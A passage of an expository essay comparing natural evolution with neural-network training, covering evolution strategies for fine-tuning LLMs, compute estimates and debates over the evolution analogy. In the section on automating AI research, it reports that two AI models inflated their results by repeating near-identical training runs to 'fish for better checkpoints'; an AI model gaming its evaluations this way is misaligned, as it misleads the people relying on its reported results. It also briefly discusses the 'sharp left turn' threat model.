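2. If the loss doesn't rise, keep the change.
3. If the loss rises by an amount ΔU, keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is. Otherwise restore the old parameters.

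When the changes are very small, this is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. The one-parameter network from earlier shows why. It has w = 1, a squared error of 16 and a slope of −16. Suppose a coin toss decides whether w goes up or down by 0.01, and β is 1. An upward change lowers the error, so the procedure always keeps it. A downward change raises the error by 0.16, so the procedure keeps it about 85 per cent of the time. On average, w rises by (0.01 − 0.85 × 0.01)/2, or about 0.0007. If the slope were twice as steep, the procedure would reject about twice as many downward changes, and the average rise would nearly double.

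However, each change the procedure keeps is more than ten times as large as the average rise, so a single run wanders a lot. Whitelam and colleagues tested their result by training a network with 90 parameters to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, while the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. They found the same pattern with a deeper network of 7,489 parameters, averaging over 100 runs.

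The proof is exact only as the changes shrink towards zero, and in practice, large enough changes make learning impossible. It doesn't cover methods in which networks exchange parts or mutations alter a network's structure. Within those limits, it shows that a search that tests random changes and keeps the better ones isn't blind. Such a search follows the slope on average, but takes a much less direct route.

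### What a calculated gradient saves

A bacterium also follows a slope without calculating it. One reply to CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, describes how *E. coli* finds food. The cell swims straight for longer when there is more food around, and otherwise tumbles to face a random direction. This works well enough in three dimensions, but an LLM has billions, one for each parameter.

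Gradient descent is practical for LLMs because backpropagation calculates the slope of the error with respect to every parameter at once. It works backwards through the network from the error, reusing intermediate results. This takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network forwards, however many parameters there are. Nudging each parameter separately and measuring the change in error would mean running a 70-billion-parameter model 70 billion times for a single step.

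Another alternative is to change all the parameters randomly, measure the result, and repeat. After n trials, one can average the random changes, giving positive weight to those that did better than average and negative weight to those that did worse. The cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true gradient measures how good it is. A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. With d parameters, the cosine is about

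√(n / (n + d))

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when a gradient is estimated from n trials in a model with d parameters, the estimate moves about √(d/n) units sideways for every unit it moves along the true gradient. With a thousand trials and a billion parameters, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.001, so the estimate points almost entirely in useless directions. Raising the cosine to 0.7 would take about a billion trials.

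### Why thirty random trials can be enough

Large models can be trained by random trials, although this calculation seems to rule it out and most researchers until recently thought it impractical. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) did it with models of up to 8 billion parameters and only 30 trials per step. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more trials per step for networks with a few million parameters at most.

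The method is a type of evolution strategy. At each step, the program makes 30 copies of the model with different random changes to every parameter and scores each copy on the task. It then adjusts the original model's parameters towards those of the copies that scored above average and away from those of the copies that scored below average.

The main task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10 per cent to 60.5 per cent, while the best standard reinforcement learning method raised it to 32.5 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 8 per cent to 61 per cent with evolution strategies and to 51 per cent with the best standard method. All methods used the same number of evaluations, and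 Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings of the standard methods separately for each model.

For a 7-billion-parameter model and 30 trials, the formula gives a cosine of about 1/15,000. Dailey and colleagues conclude that the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the direction of improvement. The model still improves because most of the irrelevant movement hardly affects its behavior.

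Research on fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model for a particular task, had pointed to this. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a few well-chosen combinations of parameters can be as effective as adjusting all the parameters. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites later evidence that a small number of directions in parameter space account for most of the improvement, including a study in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks with changes to only 13 parameters. If only a few directions matter, a random change has a good chance of going at least partly along a useful one, and the rest of the change does little harm.

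Evolution strategies can improve a model even when every trial makes it worse. Dailey and colleagues found that after some training, all 30 copies scored below the original model, yet the original kept improving. Suppose the original scores 70 and the copies score between 55 and 65 because each has received a large random change. The copy that scored 65 probably moved in a better direction than the one that scored 55. Averaging the changes keeps what the better copies have in common and shrinks the random part by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, so the improvement outweighs the damage.

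The method therefore works even if none of the copies is a good model. When Dailey and colleagues instead took a small step towards the best of the 30 copies, the model still learned, but less well. It also learned less well when they made the jolts small enough for some copies to beat the original, because random variation in the scores then hid most of the differences between directions. Natural selection has no equivalent of returning to the original and averaging. In an asexual species, if all of a parent's offspring are worse than the parent, the next generation is worse too.

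Parameter changes that are irrelevant to the task can damage a model's other abilities. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn. Evolution strategies were about as accurate as GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that calculates gradients, but changed the parameters about 90 to 110 times as much. With evolution strategies, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while with GRPO it rose slightly. But evolution strategies did better than GRPO on a test of following instructions. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also found much more forgetting with evolution strategies than with GRPO, and parameter changes about 1,000 times as large.

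All these models had already been pretrained, and a few random trials are not enough for pretraining itself. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to pretrain a small language model from scratch. They made each trial take much less computation by building its random changes out of short lists of numbers. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters would normally need about 16.8 million random numbers, but their simplest version needs only 8,192.

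Even so, pretraining needed very large numbers of trials. The model did much worse with two trials per step than with larger numbers. At 1,048,576 trials per step, it reached a slightly lower loss than a comparison network trained by backpropagation, but used about 180 times as much computing time. The two networks also had different designs, so the difference in loss doesn't come only from the training method.

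Fine-tuning was far easier. Sarkar and colleagues raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on one set of competition problems from 13 to 30 per cent in 12 hours on 32 graphics processors. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) later improved the method's results in 11 of 14 fine-tuning comparisons and found no significant loss in the other three.

Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, got improvements with only two trials per step when the model was already capable and they stopped rescaling the scores. With two trials, the usual rescaling turns even a tiny difference between the scores into a full-sized update. They don't claim that two trials are always enough.

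These results support a limited role for random trials. Once pretraining has found a good region, a few trials can improve a model within it, but finding that region without calculating gradients takes far more computation, even for a small model.

### How much computation evolution and training used

Another way to compare the two searches is to count operations, such as single additions and multiplications. In a 2020 report on forecasting AI, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that evolution used about 10⁴¹ of them. She assumed that all the nervous systems alive at any one time together did the equivalent of about 10²⁵ operations a second, mostly in tiny animals such as worms, for roughly a billion years (3 × 10¹⁶ seconds).

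Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that this figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A reply to that post pointed out that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that people often overestimate how much computation its models need, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves").

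If both figures are right, evolution used at least 10¹⁵ times as much computation as one of these training runs. The two figures count different things, so this ratio doesn't show that training is 10¹⁵ times as efficient. Cotra counted everything nervous systems did, including while animals looked for food, but left out the bodies and surroundings that a simulation might also need. The figure for Claude leaves out developers' earlier experiments and whatever it took to produce the human text that the models learned from, which people wrote with brains that evolution had already produced.

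The estimate for evolution is also very uncertain. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) calculates that repeating the evolution of nervous systems in a year would take a computer capable of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total. Most of the range comes from not knowing how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

Engineers could probably manage with far less computation than simulating evolution would take. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection acted on traits that have little to do with intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and that the same lethal mutations kept appearing. Engineers could select for intelligence directly and skip changes they know are fatal. Shulman and Bostrom said the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they had no good way to tell which.

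These numbers are large, but far too small for evolution to have worked by trying every possibility. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Even 10⁴⁰ tries would not cover all of Dawkins's phrases. If each of 10⁴⁰ creatures had tried a different DNA sequence, they could have covered every sequence of 66 letters, but the human genome has about 3 billion letters.

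### Why evolution's success is weak evidence

These estimates describe how much search took place on Earth, which may not be how much it usually takes to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom consider two possibilities. In one, intelligence evolves easily and appears on most planets with life. In the other, it takes so much luck that it appears on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who evolves and wonders about the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observer selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

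It could make Cotra's figure much too low. If a planet like Earth had a one-in-a-million chance of producing human-level intelligence, a search would need a million such planets on average to find it, which would take 10⁴⁷ operations instead of 10⁴¹.

How much this matters depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, existing is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers. That favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because more planets would then have observers. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to reaching this conclusion almost without looking at the biological evidence. They found that, under the main alternatives to the assumption, the biological evidence is compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, although it rules out many specific versions of that view.

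This problem affects training less, because researchers are there to count the failed runs whether or not any run succeeds. Outsiders may still get a distorted picture if companies publish only their successes.

### Search and learning in The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" recommends search and learning because both improve as computing power grows, which may make it sound like an argument for brute force. Sutton uses "search" mainly to mean looking ahead while the system is in use, as a chess program does when it considers possible moves and replies. He uses "learning" to mean improving the system itself from data or experience, as gradient descent does.

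One of Sutton's examples is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching very deeply on special hardware. Sutton recalls that researchers who had tried to build human understanding of chess into their programs dismissed this approach as "brute force", and he thought they had missed the lesson.

But he doesn't think computing power can replace good algorithms. He told Sequoia Capital that "you need fancy algorithms", as long as they keep improving with more computation. He also said that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict, but that researchers attached to human knowledge had tended to neglect learning. He counts LLMs as a bad example of the lesson but also a good one, because they made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation.

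A chess program can get far by searching, and learning can greatly reduce the search it needs. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means considering 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, sequences. At 60 million positions a second, that takes about half a minute. Looking one more move ahead for each side would take more than ten hours.

Even chess programs famous for their speed do not really search by brute force, because they avoid most of this work by pruning. If one reply to a move wins the queen, the program can reject the move without examining the other replies. If it always looked at the best moves first, it would need to examine only about 86,000 positions instead of 1.8 billion.

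In matches that DeepMind reported in 2018, its program AlphaZero played 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. At the time, Stockfish judged positions by rules that people had written and tuned. AlphaZero used a neural network, trained on games against itself, to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning.

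AlphaZero's network did far more arithmetic for each position than Stockfish's rules, and it ran on different hardware, so AlphaZero did not necessarily use a thousand times less computation. It had also played about 44 million games against itself beforehand. AlphaZero did much of its computation during this training, which let it spend its time during a game on the moves most likely to matter. Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020.

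An LLM that makes many attempts at a proof also combines learning with search. If a proof is 1,000 tokens long and there are 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of that length. A trained model that gets the proof right once in a hundred attempts would need a hundred attempts on average.

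## Whether evolution is a fair analogy for training

Evolution and training both build complex designs out of many small improvements, so people often use one to make predictions about the other. Karpathy uses the newborn zebra to explain why AI systems need pretraining. Some AI safety researchers expect AI to make a sudden leap because humanity did. Others think we can learn almost nothing about AI from evolution. They disagree partly about what in AI development corresponds to evolution, and partly about when a resemblance counts as evidence.

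### When an analogy is evidence

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun as Earth does, and that several of them have moons. He concluded that they might have inhabitants too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out his argument in a kind of table that the philosopher Mary Hesse introduced in 1966, with Earth in one column and Mars in the other. The features in such a table fall into three groups:

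- The positive analogy is what the two are known to share, such as orbiting the sun.
- The negative analogy is what they are known to differ in, such as the thickness of their atmospheres.
- The neutral analogy is what we know about one but not yet about the other. For Reid, this included life.

An analogical argument infers that two things share a property from the neutral analogy. Hesse saw that this inference depends on the relations within each column as well as on the resemblances between them. Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) summarises Hesse's view as being that causal relations connect the parts of a fruitful analogy. Reid's argument is weak by this standard, because having a moon does little to make a planet habitable, and Mars differs from Earth in things that matter more, such as air and liquid water.

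A single resemblance can be better evidence than Reid's whole list. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new drug, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and trials on animals and people proved him right. Both drugs act on the same receptors, which produce both the curved tail and the pain relief.

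Pietsch argues in *A causal approach to analogy* that an analogy supports a prediction when the differences between the two cases are causally irrelevant to the predicted outcome. Mice differ from people in many ways, but a trial in mice can still predict what a drug does in people if none of those differences affects how the drug works.

Comparing evolution to training can therefore support one prediction and not another. Natural selection and gradient descent both improve through small changes, so we can expect both to get stuck where no small change helps. But this similarity has no bearing on how much learning is lost when an animal dies or a training run ends. If that loss explains why human progress was so sudden, the similarity is no evidence that AI progress will be sudden too.

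A weak analogy can still be a reason to investigate. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and he then tested the idea against many facts.

### Five ways to match evolution with AI

Karpathy compares evolution to pretraining, and Buckman compares it to gradient descent in general. Alexander, in his comparison of levels of optimisation, puts the AI companies in evolution's place. Steven Byrnes, whose account of the brain Marblestone drew on, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) that training resembles an animal's learning during its lifetime. He compares the genome to program code. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, also treats a training run as a lifetime, but proposes simulating evolution by making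 changes between many such runs.

| | Evolution | Genome | Lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | Pretraining | Pretrained parameters | Later reinforcement learning |
| Buckman | Gradient descent | Trained parameters | Learning from the context |
| Byrnes | Engineers | Program code | Training |
| Alexander | AI companies | Learning algorithm | Predicting tokens in training |
| Grimmer | Changes between training runs | Starting parameters and learning rule | One training run |

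Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because both give a learner a good starting point. He told Patel about Universe, an early OpenAI project in which he tried to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so developers now build web agents on top of LLMs. A newborn zebra that moved its muscles at random would have the same problem. In both cases, a good starting point makes later learning possible, so the analogy supports the conclusion that AI needs some substitute for evolution wherever random behaviour rarely succeeds.

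The analogy is less helpful for predicting what the starting point will contain. Patel objected that evolution gives animals an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining gives models the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining gives models both, and that the knowledge may even hinder them, since agents struggle with tasks that go beyond what is on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures for solving problems, which he calls the cognitive core. In October 2025 he described this as future research.

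Buckman proposed his mapping to explain some differences between how LLMs and people learn. LLMs need far more text than anyone could read, and fine-tuning them on one skill can ruin another, while people learn from a few examples and forget gradually. These differences look like serious defects in LLMs if gradient descent corresponds to human learning. But if it corresponds to evolution, we should compare how people learn with how a model learns from its context, which also takes only a few examples.

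Figures that Patel gave Karpathy are consistent with this. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of parameters for every token of its training text. In use, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. A model therefore has room to keep far more detail about a conversation than about a typical page it trained on, although storage space is not the same as knowledge.

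Buckman also acknowledges that an LLM at the start of a conversation can already do far more than a newborn baby, which is a reason to doubt his mapping. Gradient descent has therefore produced some abilities that people learn after birth, such as using a language. What a model learns from its context also disappears with the context unless something saves it, whereas a person's learning can last for decades.

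Grimmer compares ordinary neural networks with submarines, which travel well under water but teach a biologist little about fish. To study how evolution shaped minds, he would restart training many times, changing the starting parameters and the learning rule according to how well the whole of the previous run went. In his simplest model, every failure in childhood carries some risk of death. If pₙ is the chance of surviving stage n, then fitness F is given by

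log F = Σ log pₙ, summed over all stages of childhood

Suppose one kind of animal learns slowly at first but ends up very skilled, and its chances of surviving three successive stages of life are 50, 90 and 99 per cent. Another kind starts out competent but improves less, and its chances are 80, 85 and 90 per cent. About 45 per cent of the first kind and 61 per cent of the second reach adulthood, so selection favours the second, although its adults are less skilled. Ordinary training has no such pressure for early competence, because only the finished LLM needs to predict text well. The zebra's inborn skill is therefore no reason to expect a network to be competent early in training.

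Grimmer also estimates that a line of human ancestors encountered about 730 billion words over 100,000 years, at 20,000 words a day. This is roughly comparable to the 300 billion or so tokens GPT-3 trained on. But gradient descent adjusted GPT-3's parameters directly to predict its text, while the words our ancestors encountered could affect their genes only by influencing who survived and had children.

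### Byrnes's three conditions

Byrnes was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expects to be able to build up an understanding of subjects it has never met. He calls a process that searches for a design the outer algorithm, and what it finds the inner algorithm. In human evolution, natural selection is the outer algorithm and the brain's way of working is the inner one. He thinks AGI development would resemble this only if it met three conditions:

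1. People run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, that automatically searches for an inner one.
2. The outer algorithm does most of the design work, and people don't know how the result operates. Automatically tuning a few settings in a program that people wrote doesn't count.
3. The inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the outer one. A person with a hard question to answer does not have to wait for several generations of descendants to evolve.

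Byrnes finds it plausible that AGI will meet two of these conditions, but not all three. He expects people to design the learning algorithm themselves, as they design other machines, and expects it to keep running while the system thinks. When people work on a problem, what they learn in the first few minutes changes how they think in the next few, so it makes little sense to separate the learning algorithm from the system that thinks. In his preferred analogy, which he calls "intelligent design, not evolution", engineers take evolution's place by writing the code.

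The LLMs of late 2026 come closer to meeting all three conditions than Byrnes expected AGI to. Gradient descent searches for the parameters automatically. Engineers wrote the architecture and the training program, but not the methods the network uses, which is why Anthropic's researchers had to study Claude to find out how it predicts line breaks. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games while its parameters stayed fixed. Byrnes had accepted that GPT-3 was a learning algorithm in a loose sense, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough on its own for AGI. Astra's success at the games weakens that doubt, at least for short tasks.

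Training may even produce a form of gradient descent inside the network. Karpathy told Patel about research on networks trained to continue lists of number pairs that lie on a line. For example, given (1, 3) and (2, 6), such a network should pair 4 with 12 without any change to its parameters. Researchers found that its internal calculations had something in common with gradient descent. They also set a network's parameters by hand to show that it could carry out gradient descent internally. Karpathy thought LLMs might do something similar when they learn from context, but said nobody knows.

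### Whether people have to invent learning algorithms

Byrnes has two main reasons for thinking that people will design AGI's learning algorithm. The first is how engineers have copied nature before. The Wright brothers, for example, took ideas from soaring birds but did not breed thousands of generations of aircraft. The second is that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, including the temporal difference learning described earlier.

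He thinks there is a good reason for this. Automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. One example is a program that recognises trucks, which has to allow for their many shapes and colours. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run but rest on a few simple principles. If testing an image classifier takes a thousandth of a second, a million tests take about 17 minutes. If testing a learning algorithm takes a week, a million tests take about 19,000 years, unless many run at once.

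In 2025, Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a counterexample in *Nature*. They used two kinds of network. The first kind, the agents, played games. Besides choosing actions, they made predictions, some of which had no meaning fixed in advance. The second kind served as the learning rule. It took as input an agent's actions and the rewards that followed, then calculated targets for the agent's choices and predictions to move towards. An outer process adjusted this second network so that agents learning from it earned more reward.

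The rule discovered using 57 Atari games beat every existing rule on those games. It also beat several leading hand-designed algorithms on tests that weren't used to discover it. Byrnes had written in 2021 that he knew of no automatically designed learning algorithm that achieved state-of-the-art results, and this one did. But Oh and colleagues had chosen the networks and the general form of the rule, and the agents still used gradient descent to move towards their targets. The search therefore did much more than tune a few settings, but much less than evolution, which had nobody to set up the problem. The cost argument also still applies to LLMs, since a single large pretraining run costs far more than a set of Atari agents.

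AI could also take over inventing learning algorithms by doing what human researchers do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by Epoch AI. People had recently published a training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a method that matched its gains. Neither model had seen the published method or had internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and a strong existing method to improve on.

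On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for speed. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs, which Fable 5 said it did "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Choosing the best run can make a useless method look like progress. If the method's scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

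Newer models that had probably read about the human method during training also fell short of it, which suggests that carrying out an idea was as hard as coming up with one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents spent six days on each of the research questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions.

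The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, provides similar evidence. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, people devised deep improvements such as Muon, which adjusts the steps of gradient descent and cut training time by 21 per cent. AI systems helped with four recent improvements. So people still seem to invent most of the important learning algorithms, but Byrnes's claim describes the present balance of work and is not a permanent rule. The Epoch test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye point out that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

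### Pope's explanation of humanity's leap

Some AI safety researchers predict a "sharp left turn", in which AI abilities suddenly become much greater and more general while the methods for keeping AI safe stop working. One argument is that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce human brains, but humans then built modern civilisation in a tiny fraction of that time. On this view, gradient descent could likewise produce an inner learner that improves much faster than gradient descent can improve it.

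The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (Pope, 2023) that humanity's leap had a cause that AI training lacks. In most animal species, he argues, each generation learns a great deal, but that learning dies with it and only genetic changes carry over. Human culture let people pass on some of what they had learned, so each generation could start from better information than the one before.

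His estimate of the effect goes like this:

- A brain that makes two learning updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation.
- Evolution makes one update to the species in that time.
- If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, that still leaves the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation.

Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The figure assumes that one update in a brain is worth one generation of selection. Pope thinks this is cautious because brains probably learn more from each update, but there is no common unit for comparing the two. The fraction of learning that culture preserves is also an assumption. The estimate is best read as showing that the gap could be enormous.

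AI developers use most of their computation to train one large model, whose parameters keep the effects of earlier steps, apart from whatever it forgets. Unlike evolution, they don't run billions of learning steps and then delete the learner, keeping only a slight change to its starting point. Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop, and Pope cites a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner loop, which is still tiny compared with a factor of a billion. Later work got about the same performance with almost none of that extra computation.

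Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope thinks that reusing the work done on earlier models would not cause a similar leap, because each leading model uses much more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so recovering all of that work would help only slightly.

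Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from its safety record, because none of them would do that. He thinks AI could still improve very quickly, for instance by doing AI research or gathering its own training data. But he would predict the effects from what we know about AI rather than from human evolution, since people have never been able to redesign their own brains.

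His argument applies better to training than to use. When an LLM works out something new in a conversation, it normally loses it when the conversation ends, much as an animal's learning dies with it. Karpathy told Patel in 2025 that LLMs had no real equivalent of culture, and wondered why an LLM couldn't write a book for other LLMs to read. Agents that keep notes have since taken a first step toward this. If models began to share most of what they learned in use, progress could speed up for a reason similar to the one Pope gives for humanity. The size of the effect would depend on how many of the lessons now lost are both new and useful to others.

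### Whether a known cause cancels a precedent

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Pope that an event can remain evidence after someone has explained it. If a company had built the world's best cars but used landmines as hubcaps, he argued, we would have learned something about how far to trust companies. He also argued that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, a leap in AI would surely seem less likely, so civilisation's actual leap should make one in AI seem more likely.

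We can use Bayes' rule to see how much this matters. Suppose there is initially a 50 per cent probability that optimising processes in general tend to produce such leaps. If they do, assume humanity's leap was practically certain. If they don't, and nothing peculiar to evolution made a leap likely, assume its chance was 10 per cent. Seeing the leap then raises the probability of a general tendency to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent.

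Pope thinks that evolution's loss of learning made a leap practically certain with or without a general tendency. In that case the probability of a general tendency stays at 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent. But someone who is only 80 per cent sure of Pope's explanation should put the chance of a leap without a general tendency at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability of a general tendency then rises to 55 per cent, or to 65 per cent for someone who is only 50 per cent sure of the explanation. Mowshowitz is right that the precedent is some evidence of a general tendency, but how strong it is depends on how well we understand the precedent's cause.

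Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks we understand it poorly. He points out that animals already passed things on to their young in many ways besides genes, including teaching, imitation and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when a monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing. Kulveit takes these neurons as a sign that monkeys had the means to copy a great deal of behaviour. He asks why evolution had not already exploited passing on more learning if it brought such a large advantage.

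Kulveit suggests that the important change may have been culture, which began a second evolutionary process running on human brains. A technique or story spreads if each person who knows it passes it on to more than one other person on average. If 100 people know a technique and the average is 1.1, nearly 12,000 people learn it in the 50th round of learning. If the average is 0.9, the technique has practically died out by then. A slight improvement in speech or memory could therefore have had a sudden effect. So could the chance discovery of a particularly useful idea, even if people had long been able to pass ideas on.

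This makes a leap in AI harder to rule out, because even with a good way to transmit knowledge, the most important ideas might not have appeared yet. It doesn't show that a leap is likely, and Kulveit himself thinks we don't know what the counterpart of culture in AI would be. Pope's account still identifies a large difference between evolution and training. It refutes the simple argument that AI must leap because humanity did, but it can't establish that AI will improve smoothly.

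### What each mapping implies about a missing ability

Continual learning, an ability LLMs lack, illustrates the practical value of these mappings. Karpathy told Patel that evolution favours learning during life when surroundings change too unpredictably for it to build in the right behaviour. Pretraining creates a similar pressure within a text. The network can't store the plot of every new story in advance, so it has to learn from the earlier pages to predict the later ones. But that objective doesn't reward it for remembering a story after the text ends. If pretraining or gradient descent is the counterpart of evolution, we should expect LLMs to learn well within a context and poorly across contexts, as they do.

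If the genome corresponds instead to program code, current AI lacks continual learning because engineers have not yet written a good enough algorithm for it. They could invent one next year or struggle for decades, and we can't tell which from how long evolution took. Byrnes compares the missing algorithm to the transformer, the architecture behind LLMs. GPT-3 could not have existed in 2015 because nobody had invented transformers yet.

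Karpathy writes that "commercial evolution" shapes LLMs far more than biological evolution does. If companies are the counterpart of evolution, what customers will pay for helps predict which abilities developers will work on, including continual learning, but not whether they will succeed, since demand for an ability does not make it technically possible.

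## What animals inherit and how much data each needs to learn

An old complaint about LLMs is that they need far more data than people do. If pretraining is the counterpart of evolution, a fair comparison has to include what a person inherits.

In June 2026, Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, but that is near the top of the range. The ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion. An English word is also about 1.3 tokens on average, so counting both sides in tokens lowers every ratio by about a quarter.

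Humans and LLMs don't reach the same level of skill, so comparing how much data they use isn't a fair test of sample efficiency. Nobody who has taken in 200 million words can answer questions on maritime law, organic chemistry and Swahili grammar as well as an LLM can. Part of the ratio therefore reflects how much more the LLM has learned. But breadth doesn't explain Patel's second comparison. An experienced programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn one more language, yet AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill, even though their models have already finished pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model may then attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times.

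The ratio also depends on which of the learner's hours are counted. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance system in control, or about 330 million hours at 30 miles an hour. If Tesla trained on all of it, that would be 17 million times the teenager's practice. But the teenager has also spent 16 years, or about 93,000 waking hours, learning how things move. Counting those hours lowers the ratio to about 3,600.

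### What fits in a genome

One reply to Patel is that evolution counts as the animal's pretraining. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, the size of a text file with one byte per letter of DNA, but its real capacity is smaller. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). Each pair has four possibilities and so carries at most two bits, which gives a maximum of 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to an old compact disc. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's rough figure for the largest current ones, takes up 5 terabytes at one byte per parameter, more than 6,000 times the genome's maximum.

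*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) makes a similar calculation for the brain. Specifying which of 10¹¹ neurons a connection leads to takes about 37 bits. With 10¹⁴ connections, a complete wiring diagram would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, almost 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome has plenty of room to list them all. A mammal's genome has room only for rules that guide the brain's growth. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

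Such rules can still produce a lot of behaviour. A colt can walk within hours of birth, though its genome is about as small as ours. Zador also describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Young raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

A small set of inherited rules can also greatly reduce the data an animal needs. Zador asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would say 10, but a polynomial with five adjustable numbers can fit all four numbers and give 42 next. Someone who assumes the pattern is a straight line needs two points to find it, while someone who allows any polynomial up to degree 999 needs 1,000. The straight-line assumption takes a few words to state and saves 998 data points. So although the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained LLM, we can't tell from its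 size how much learning the inherited rules make unnecessary.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

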